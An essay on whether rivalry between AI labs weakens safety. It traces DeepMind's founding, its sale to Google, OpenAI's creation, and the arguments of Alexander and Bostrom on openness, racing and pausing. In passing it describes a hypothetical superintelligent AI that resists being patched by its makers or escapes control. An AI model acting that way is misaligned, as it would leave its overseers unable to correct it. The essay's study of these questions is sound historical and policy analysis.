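# Does competition between AI labs erode attention to safety? The DeepMind founders' objections to OpenAI and the argument since

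## DeepMind, Google and the founding of OpenAI, 2010 to 2015

AI labs are the handful of organisations that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. They also believed that AGI could be disastrous if someone built it carelessly, and OpenAI's founders shared that fear. Competition between labs matters for safety because a lab that expects a rival to reach AGI first has a reason to move faster and take fewer precautions. This pressure is usually called race dynamics.

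The dispute over race dynamics began when OpenAI was founded in December 2015. DeepMind had been working towards AGI in London since 2010, and OpenAI had much the same goal. DeepMind's founders objected that a second lab would start a race, and that racing labs would be worse at noticing where they might go wrong. OpenAI's founders saw more danger in leaving AGI to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. The two groups knew each other well and had some of the same backers.

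### DeepMind and its founders

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman on 15 November 2010. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use intelligence to solve everything else. This was an eccentric goal to announce at the time. AI programs each did a single job, such as translating text or recognising photographs. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do those jobs and also read physics papers, write novels and devise investment strategies.

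Many who expect AGI also expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. One common reason, which Hodson gives, is that the skull limits the size of a human brain and the body limits its energy supply, while a program can run on as many processors as its owners can find.

The three founders had different backgrounds. Hassabis was a chess prodigy from north London who wrote the video game Theme Park as a teenager. He later ran his own game studio, closed it in 2005, and took a PhD in neuroscience at University College London, where he studied memory and imagination. He wanted to copy the brain's general methods of learning but not its wiring.

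Legg, a New Zealander, was the theorist. tianpan.co (2026), a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes Legg's doctoral work in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had described an ideally intelligent agent mathematically. Hutter's agent could never be run because it needs infinite computing power, but it gave "superintelligent machine" an exact meaning, and Legg titled his 2008 thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. He met Hassabis at University College London the following year. Suleyman had no technical training. He had dropped out of Oxford, co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and he knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother.

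### Why they thought AGI dangerous

The best contemporary record of the founders' fears predates the company by a year. On 31 October 2009 Legg lectured to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, and one blogger wrote the talk up two days later: Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. The last of Legg's 43 slides set out what he called the Halloween Scenario. He assumed that three things would be true by the early 2020s:

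- Desktop computers would manage a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and reproduce deep belief networks, a type of layered neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

He concluded from these that many research groups would be working on brain-like AGI. Some would show promising results and so get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktop machines of the day. An almost human-level program might then become superintelligent quite suddenly, with unpredictable results. The people working on "Friendly AI", a framework for keeping an AI safe however intelligent it became, did not expect to have a practical theory by that date.

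The danger Legg described in 2009 was that people would learn how to build AGI before they learned how to make it safe. His scenario included many groups, but as far as Wood records, he did not argue that rivalry would make any of them careless. Wood himself came closer to the later dispute. He thought it would be very hard to shift effort from AGI towards safety, because researchers were working independently in many parts of the world.

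Shane Legg discussed the risks of AI in an interview with the website Less Wrong in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes him as talking "very candidly" about them. He called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was if people did AI badly, he said that within a year or so of human-level AI it was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He thought too few people were worried, but that if more were, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

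Legg's reasons in 2011 for trying to build AGI despite this belief included giving safety research something to work on. He thought abstract analysis of AGI's dangers would be shaky without a concrete understanding of how an AGI would function. Suleyman told the New York Times, for a history of the period, that the benefits were huge and the aim was to "mitigate the downsides", not to stop or pause. That history, reprinted by ABS News Service as *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), drew on interviews with more than 80 people. It reports that the three men believed their grasp of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Much of what is publicly known about the events of 2012 to 2015 comes from this history, and so from memories at least eight years old.

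The same fear led Elon Musk, who was then running the rocket company SpaceX, to invest in DeepMind. DeepMind's first large investor was Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference held by Thiel's fund and went to see the SpaceX factory. Over lunch, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Musk had not considered this. According to *The control key* (2023), an account in TIME magazine, he was silent for almost a minute, and afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

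### The sale to Google and its two conditions

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In January 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google, for $600 million according to Hodson and $650 million according to ABS News Service.

The two accounts also differ on why DeepMind sold. In the later one, the turning point was an auction in late 2012 at a hotel on Lake Tahoe, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, offered himself and two graduate students to the highest bidder. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. As the biggest companies began to compete for researchers on this scale, Hassabis decided he had no choice but to sell. Hodson, who spoke to 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports instead that DeepMind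 had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, though Google's money and computing power were attractive. If the later account is right, DeepMind had already lost one of its own safeguards to competition almost two years before OpenAI existed. However, that competition was for staff, and no one was yet close enough to AGI to cut corners in reaching it.

The founders tried to replace the lost independence with two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology. They seem to have meant it, since they turned down a bigger payout from Facebook, which would not accept the conditions.

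News reports from around that time describe the board as closer to a company committee than an independent body. Android Authority reported Hassabis saying that Google had to form an "internal ethics committee" as a condition of the sale, and 9to5Google carried a report that he was setting up an ethics board "inside Google". Hassabis did not sound hurried about it, and said with a laugh that DeepMind was still playing Atari games. Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* reported that he told an audience in London that something so powerful called for thought about ethics, and that human-level machine intelligence was at least a few more decades away.

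Hodson reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed a contract before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drafted the agreement, which on paper gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, so that Google could not simply take it. This account relies on one person familiar with the transaction, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Another source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board, whose membership both companies kept secret.

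### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. ABS News Service bases its account on three people familiar with the meeting. Google sent its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Musk was there, along with DeepMind's founders, the investor Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival.

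DeepMind's founders reported that they were continuing their work and knew that the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He predicted an explosion of disinformation and said AI would replace so many jobs that the public would blame Google for stealing their livelihoods. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth, through a universal basic income, with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

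The board never met again, and there are clear reasons why its one meeting settled so little. The argument people remember was about jobs and who should pay for lost ones, while the board's purpose was to decide who would control an AGI. The Google executives, whose company now owned DeepMind outright, did not accept that there was a problem of the kind Suleyman described. Musk did, but he had lost his stake in DeepMind, and with it any hold over the company, when Google bought it. As Hodson describes the agreement, the board would have real power only once there was an AGI to control. There was none in 2015, so the board had nothing to decide yet.

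Musk and Page had also argued late into the night at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley that July over whether AI would destroy humanity. Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and the two men stopped speaking soon afterwards. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had already emailed Musk in May to suggest a new AI lab. The plan for OpenAI came out of a dinner that Musk, Altman and several researchers had at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, California, a few weeks after the party.

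### OpenAI

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money for investors (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, was hired away from Google to be research director. The other seven founding members were engineers and scientists, including John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba and Andrej Karpathy.

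The announcement did not use the term AGI, but it described future AI that would match humans at "virtually every intellectual task". It said such AI could benefit society enormously, or damage it just as much "if built or used incorrectly". OpenAI wanted a leading research institution to be in place by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

Emails released by OpenAI show that Altman and Musk still disagreed about the nonprofit form three weeks before the launch. On 20 November, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. The public announcement did not include the consent rule. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange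 while Musk was suing it, so the selection served one side, but the messages date from 2015.

OpenAI's promise of openness was weaker than its reputation. On launch day, Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, told readers of Fortune that OpenAI would make any advances public. OpenAI had written only that it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents it had with the world. There is also an unexplained difference between two copies of the announcement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, posted a copy that same day (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*), which says that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own website, the sentence now ends "as possible". The difference matters a little because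 whether wide distribution was safe became one of the points in dispute.

OpenAI's announcement said that its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The figure was Musk's idea. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email that this would sound hopeless next to what others were spending. He suggested announcing a billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk testified in 2026 that he had contributed $38 million and had held back because he lost faith in the mission, according to the trial coverage in *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). DeepMind's founders could not have known any of this in December 2015, when their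 new rival appeared to have a billion dollars behind it.

They also knew some of the donors. Thiel had been DeepMind's first major investor. Musk had invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it, and he and Hoffman had both heard DeepMind's founders report on their work at a meeting at SpaceX four months earlier. Hassabis raised his objections with Musk by email.

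## The case for one careful lab: what DeepMind's founders objected to

Hassabis emailed Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. The email became public ten years later through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) gives the full text. Hassabis said he had seen Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI giving interviews in praise of open-source AI, meaning AI whose code anyone can download, run and change. He wrote that openness was "not some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He thought there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to a blog post that made some of the more obvious arguments, mentioned "other important considerations" without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

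Hassabis did not mention a race in the email or complain that a second lab existed. Musk passed the message to Sutskever, who agreed that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI.

Later accounts of the dispute run together three objections that need different evidence:

- **Starting a race.** A lab that is alone in front can take its time. Once a second lab has the same goal, both have a reason to hurry.
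- **Missing mistakes.** Labs in a hurry notice fewer of the places where their own work might go wrong.
- **Arming the careless.** A lab that publishes everything gives its results to people who will take no precautions with them.

Only the objection about arming the careless survives in a founder's own words from the time.

### What dates from 2015 and what came later

Shane Legg had a public chance to criticise OpenAI in the month it launched, when he spoke at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at the field's main annual conference. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reported the discussion. Two other panellists, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, thought AGI too distant to spend time on. Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He wanted researchers to start on the technical, social and legal questions early, rather than "after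 you already need some good answers". A race between labs would leave less time for that work, but in Conn's account Legg did not make that connection or mention OpenAI or competition.

Few people outside DeepMind criticised OpenAI in public either. *What just happened?*, a later essay on the history of AI safety research, found very few discussions of the question before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Its author admits to downvoting a critical post, probably for fear that people who worked on AI safety would alienate OpenAI. Since even independent writers held back for reasons like this, the founders' public silence is only weak evidence that they had no worries.

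*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog essay by one of the few critics, directly states the objection about starting a race. People had come to see OpenAI as a credible close competitor to DeepMind, and the essay argues that however dangerous DeepMind might have been on its own, a close competitor "makes them more dangerous, not less". This is an outsider's reasoning, not evidence of what Hassabis, Legg or Suleyman thought.

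The main source for the founders' objections is *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby compares OpenAI's founding to the Fall in the Garden of Eden, at least for people who had hoped a single lab would build AGI. Mallaby adds that Hassabis "was also angry in a simpler way". Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman to the SpaceX meeting in good faith. They had listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in his view, used what they heard to double-cross him.

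Mallaby worked on the book for nearly four years, so the memories he collected were at least six years old. At a launch event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he said he had interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoken to about a hundred other people, but not Altman. He also let Hassabis read the manuscript and comment on it, without promising to change anything. The book is good evidence of how Hassabis now remembers 2015, but somewhat weaker evidence of what he thought at the time.

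At the same event, Mallaby gave a calmer picture of DeepMind in the winter of 2015 to 2016, calling the company "super chill". He said its leaders had tried hard to stop Sutskever from leaving Google for OpenAI and were a little bothered to lose him, but they were far ahead and did not really worry about OpenAI until ChatGPT. The two pictures are compatible if Hassabis felt betrayed but not threatened. In that case, OpenAI's founding did not make DeepMind hurry at the time. A lab sure of its lead has no reason to cut corners, so any race that OpenAI started would have begun in earnest only some years later.

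### Alexander's essay on open AI

The blog post that Hassabis sent to Musk was Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large following among people interested in AI risk, published it six days after OpenAI's launch. He was responding to an interview in which Musk and Altman said that if everyone had AI, the well-meaning majority could restrain a "Dr. Evil" who misused it.

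Alexander thought they were worried about the wrong kind of person. He wrote that if anyone could control the first superintelligence, that would already be better than we have any right to expect. He described a race between two other people, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and he will test his AI for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and only wants to finish first.

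Dr. Amoral has the advantage because building an AI is quicker without years of testing afterwards. He "will win any fair fight", so Dr. Good needs an unfair advantage. The hope had been that the best researchers would all see what was at stake and join Dr. Good's team, giving him a long lead. But if Dr. Good publishes the principles of AI and holds off building a superintelligence until his tests are done, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on his machine first. Making all results public therefore lets the most careless person able to use them set the pace for everyone.

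Alexander's conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from quite weak to superhuman in a very short time. He drew on the history of evolution, in which it took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He guessed that intelligence takes hard design work up to some fairly low level, perhaps that of a cow, and that after this it is mostly a matter of size. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal, but a programmer without that limit might get from a cow's intelligence to a human's, and then far beyond it, by simulating more neurons.

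The other assumption is that powerful AI is hard to control. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally directs someone over a cliff despite having a simple job, years of engineering behind it and tens of millions of users. Google can patch the program when this happens. A much more intelligent system might resist being patched, so its makers would have to find the faults while it was still weak. That would take much thought and careful testing, and Dr. Good would not have time for it if Dr. Amoral already had the code.

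This is the closest Alexander came to the objection about missing mistakes. But Dr. Amoral misses faults because he never looks for them, not because he is in a hurry. Alexander gave no evidence for the further claim that careful people who are looking for faults will notice fewer of them when a rival is close behind.

He acknowledged that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, the main worry is who controls it, and that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" in that case. But he thought the dangers OpenAI wanted to prevent, such as one company dominating AI or the rich getting better versions of it, were small compared with human extinction. He also expected governments to step in before any company grew powerful enough to defy them.

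Near the end of the essay that Hassabis recommended, Alexander suggested that the race was under way before OpenAI, which counts against the idea that OpenAI started it. From talking to people in the field, he had the impression that competition was already "heating up", with teams moving so fast that he could not see how anyone careful would keep pace and stay careful. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by a Dr. Good to get in front, and so partly a response to the race. He named no teams, so it is unclear whether he considered DeepMind careful or careless.

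### Bostrom on openness and pausing

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, made a more careful version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), a few months after OpenAI was founded. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread concern about AI, and Alexander relied heavily on it. In the paper's first footnote, Bostrom thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, among others, for comments and discussion. This means the three knew the argument and had discussed it with him, but it doesn't prove they agreed, since people thank critics as well as allies.

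Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought it would probably do good in the short term by making useful software cheap and spreading it quickly. The problems would arise shortly before superintelligence. If every lab has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the lead at about the same time.

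A close race leaves labs no time to pause for safety work. Suppose some of that work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI is finished. A lab with a two-year lead can stop to do it, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place, perhaps to someone less careful. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will carry on without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to. Bostrom added that safeguards might also make an AI less effective. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a lab with a big lead could use it and stay ahead.

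A team might clearly see a fault in its AI and still decide that it cannot stop to fix it, so this argument doesn't assume that anyone is reckless or even inattentive. That makes it a stronger case against racing than Alexander's, which depends on a Dr. Amoral.

Bostrom also used a small model to show why a big lab benefits from secrecy, though he called it too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A researcher working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share their ideas finds each one with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

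With three key ideas, a rate of 0.01 per year and ten years of work in secret, the lone researcher has slightly less than one chance in a thousand of success. A group of ten has about one chance in four, which is almost 300 times as high. If everyone publishes, the winner only has to add the last missing idea to a common stock, so a group's chance grows roughly in proportion to its size and the largest lab loses most of the advantage it has under secrecy.

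This is an argument for secrecy if you trust the largest lab, and for publishing if you don't. Bostrom recognized this. He wrote that a close race would make a small group less likely to capture the future, and noted that reducing this risk was one of OpenAI's stated aims. He was less convinced that many AIs would keep each other in check, because AIs built on the same published code may all have the same fault.

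Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and a lab's goals was plausibly good in both the short and long term, and he did not recommend secrecy across the board. He noted that DeepMind's parent company, Google, was not especially secretive either, since its researchers regularly presented their latest work at conferences and it had released some of its machine-learning software. In early 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI differed mainly in what they said they would publish once AI became dangerous, and less in what they were already publishing.

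### The singleton plan

The alternative to a race was for one lab to develop AGI alone and make it safe before release. People around DeepMind called this a "singleton" scenario. The term comes from Bostrom, but he meant something larger, a world in which a single body makes decisions at the highest level, so that the major problems of global coordination are solved. A democratic world government would be one example. One lab with a long lead might help bring about a singleton, but it would not be one itself.

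According to Mallaby, in a passage that the LessWrong *Book review* quotes, Hassabis shared the assumption that a singleton gave "the best shot at safe AI". He imagined gathering a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, where they would work only on creating a safe superintelligence. Mallaby traces the picture to two places: the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel that Hassabis loves, and the secret camp in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, and Mallaby does not present it as a written plan. Put together with Bostrom's argument about pausing, it would go roughly like this:

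1. The best researchers join one lab, and nobody outside can keep up with it.
2. The lab builds more and more capable AI, and keeps the results that others could misuse to itself.
3. Shortly before AGI, it stops making the AI more capable and puts everyone to work on safety.
4. It releases the AI once it is confident of controlling it, and shares the benefits.

Hassabis has since favoured a more public version. Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis had long wanted an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, to set AI policies that national governments could enforce. The Wire's review of the biography, *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, describes the body's role as overseeing the last steps to AGI. No single company would then control the riskiest part of the work.

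The one-lab plan can work only if the lab keeps its lead for long enough, deserves the trust the plan requires, and can tell when to stop.

### Could one lab have kept its lead?

The lead had to last only as long as the safety work took, which is six months in Bostrom's example. Nobody knew in 2015 how long that work would take, and nobody knows now, but needing only a temporary lead makes the plan less far-fetched than a permanent monopoly would be.

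Still, the first step was already doubtful before OpenAI existed. Google, which owned DeepMind, had a second strong AI lab, Google Brain, at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the two teams competed and did not like each other. Facebook and Baidu also had research groups. Their leaders did not take AGI seriously, but the groups were training researchers and publishing methods that could help someone else pursue it. Legg himself had predicted in 2009 that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s.

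A lab can also lose its lead by being wrong. Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence" in Mallaby's phrase. Around 2019, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve if models were made bigger, and it fell behind for a while. Without a rival to demonstrate this, DeepMind might have taken longer to learn it. That would have slowed everyone down, as believers in the plan wanted, but it would also have left an opening for the next group willing to spend money on large models, which might not have cared about safety.

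Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer disagrees, putting most of the blame on Altman and Musk and noting that even hostile countries have agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The two views are closer than they look, because even if someone was certain to challenge DeepMind eventually, OpenAI may have brought the challenge forward by several years, and the plan needed only a limited amount of time.

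### Could the lab be trusted?

DeepMind's founders had a competitive interest in opposing a second lab. They led the field, and OpenAI was hiring from the same small pool of researchers. Mallaby thinks Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely". In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby also repeated what he called the classic criticism, that Hassabis is so consumed with winning that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

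Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at DeepMind's rival OpenAI, that Hassabis planned to become an "AGI dictator". The court documents include a September 2017 message in which Sutskever told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship". Musk's fear may help to explain why he wanted a second lab, but it is not evidence that Hassabis had such a plan.

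The founders' behaviour is more telling, because they did not trust Google with AGI either. They had made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and it met once. From 2015 they sought independence from Google in an effort called Project Mario. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help DeepMind leave, according to Axios, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Hoffman was one of OpenAI's donors, and one of the two men who had supposedly double-crossed Hassabis at SpaceX. If the anger was as deep as Mallaby describes, the desire to leave Google was evidently stronger.

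Google did not let them go. The Wire also lists an independent review panel for DeepMind's health work among the failed attempts at governance. These failures damage the case for one careful lab more than doubts about Hassabis's character do. Under the plan, the rest of the world would stand back while one group built AGI. That group was a subsidiary of Google, and its founders never got a working oversight board or their independence. Someone could have accepted all of Hassabis's reasoning about races and still not wanted Google to be the only company building AGI.

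OpenAI's founders made the same kind of assumption about themselves. Mallaby told Mounk that the early talks between Musk and Altman were all about being safer than DeepMind, "like a competitive safety thing". The founders of both labs could agree that a careful lab should get there first, but they disagreed about which lab that was.

After outside control failed, the remaining argument was for Hassabis's personal influence. Mallaby considered it at the Council on Foreign Relations event, reasoning that nothing would improve if Hassabis gave up AI for a professorship in theoretical physics, so staying involved might be a legitimate choice. But Google decides who leads DeepMind, and it changed how the lab is led in August 2026. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the lab as being under new leadership. Koray Kavukcuoglu now reports directly to Google's chief executive,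 Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of CEO. Employees told Fortune that they saw power moving from London to Mountain View.

### Would anyone know when to stop?

The plan also needs a recognisable point at which the lab stops building and starts checking. Whether there is one depends on how AI improves, and the founders' circle had no settled view on that. In Legg's 2009 scenario, a program became superintelligent quite suddenly. But Conn reported that the panellists at the December 2015 symposium, including Legg, all agreed that AI would get smarter in increments and that there would be no single "event". About three weeks later, Hassabis recommended an essay whose main argument depends on a sudden jump.

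If the jump is sudden, the lab has to stop while its AI still looks harmless, perhaps no smarter than a cow, and its researchers have to accept months or years of delay because of a danger they cannot yet see. If progress is gradual, there is more warning, but each new system is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, which turned out fine, so there is always a case for going one step further. Alexander conceded that gradual progress also weakens the argument against openness, because it gives people time to notice and correct problems.

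On either view of progress, the founders were right that a lab on its own would find it easier to stop than a lab with a rival close behind. But the lone lab still might not stop, because pride, curiosity or an impatient owner can keep a team going without any competitor.

### Hassabis in 2025

In February 2025, Hassabis told a reporter at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris, that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it from becoming unsafe. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* paraphrases him here rather than quoting him. Even so, this is the plainest public link he makes between competition and safety in the interviews and emails discussed here. He made it nine years after his email to Musk, while heading one of the labs in the race.

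He also still worried about giving the technology to careless people. He called Google a "huge proponent of open science and open source" and said publishing sped up progress. But he asked how anyone could stop "bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends", and expected the problem to grow as AI systems became able to act on their own.

He no longer talked about a secluded group of scientists. The competitors he mentioned to Axios were countries, and he said any rules would have to be international. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, and he admitted that agreement seemed very difficult and that he had no specific plan for reaching it. He said governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part because AGI was "too important for it only to be one set of people working on this".

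## The case for a second lab: OpenAI's answer

Ten years before Hassabis said in Paris that AGI should not be left to one set of people, OpenAI's founders thought the same, and they had Google in mind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"*, 2024). He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with about 50 of the best researchers and a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

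OpenAI's founders never wrote down their whole case in one place, but their messages together make roughly this argument. Nobody can prevent AGI, so the choice is about who builds it. The worst builder would be a single person or company that ends up controlling it alone, and Google was on course to be that company. A nonprofit with no shareholders could be trusted to behave better.

### The lawsuit that made the emails public

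Most of these messages are public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. They are better evidence of what people thought in 2015 than interviews from years later, since the founders wrote them at the time and mostly for each other. But each side chose what to publish. Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a 2017 call to argue that he had wanted OpenAI to stay essentially philanthropic. In the fuller notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company that would still be "essentially philanthropic".

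The trial did not settle whose account was right. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The judge upheld the verdict and Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

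### If nobody can stop it

Altman didn't say why he thought AI was unstoppable, though the number of groups already working on neural networks was a decent reason to think so. Even if he was right, starting another lab could make AGI arrive sooner or with less care. In his email, he treated the timing as fixed and asked only who should be first, so he didn't address the effects of adding a lab, which were what DeepMind's founders cared about.

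Altman did want governments to impose some restraint. He promised Musk that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation", and by June he was preparing a public letter on the subject. But he put starting a competitor first. He proposed holding the letter until the lab was under way, then presenting it as something he had been thinking about since starting work.

### One person in charge

Musk's fear of a monopoly was hard to separate from his fear of Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not explain the phrase, but he may have meant the singleton idea. Brockman testified in 2026 that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to The Verge's *Google's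 AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Mallaby reports, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, that Musk's evidence was Evil Genius, a computer game Hassabis had once worked on.

Other people around OpenAI shared this fear. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to the lab, begged him to find some way to slow Hassabis down because she thought there was "a very low probability of a good future" otherwise, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. These messages are good evidence that Musk's circle was afraid, but they contain very little about what Hassabis had done.

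Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a much better version of the argument, against Musk. By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders and Musk agreed that the lab needed a for-profit company to raise money. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, with 50 to 60% of the shares and control of the board at the start. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent him an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which OpenAI has since published. They warned that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but the negotiation had persuaded them that control mattered a great deal to him. They shared his worry that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

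The important words are "if you chose to". If AGI gives enormous power to whoever controls it, then a structure that depends on that person's good intentions is unsafe, so the argument doesn't require proof that Hassabis or Musk is a bad man. Brockman and Sutskever raised the same suspicion about Altman in the same email, asking why he cared so much about being CEO.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. Because making the argument put their funding at risk, it is hard to dismiss as a pretext for competing with Google. Musk had defended his control a week earlier, writing that it would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

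Still, Brockman and Sutskever admitted in the email that they had been careless about what control of AGI would mean for the world, because taking their own success seriously had "seemed so hubristic". The admission was awkward because OpenAI had by then existed for almost two years, with the stated aim of keeping this power out of a few hands.

Musk's other worry, about Google's co-founder Larry Page, had more to do with safety than with power. Before Google bought DeepMind, Musk spent an hour on Skype trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). At the trial he testified that Page had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as the AI survived. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him saying that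 OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist", and that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source non-profit".

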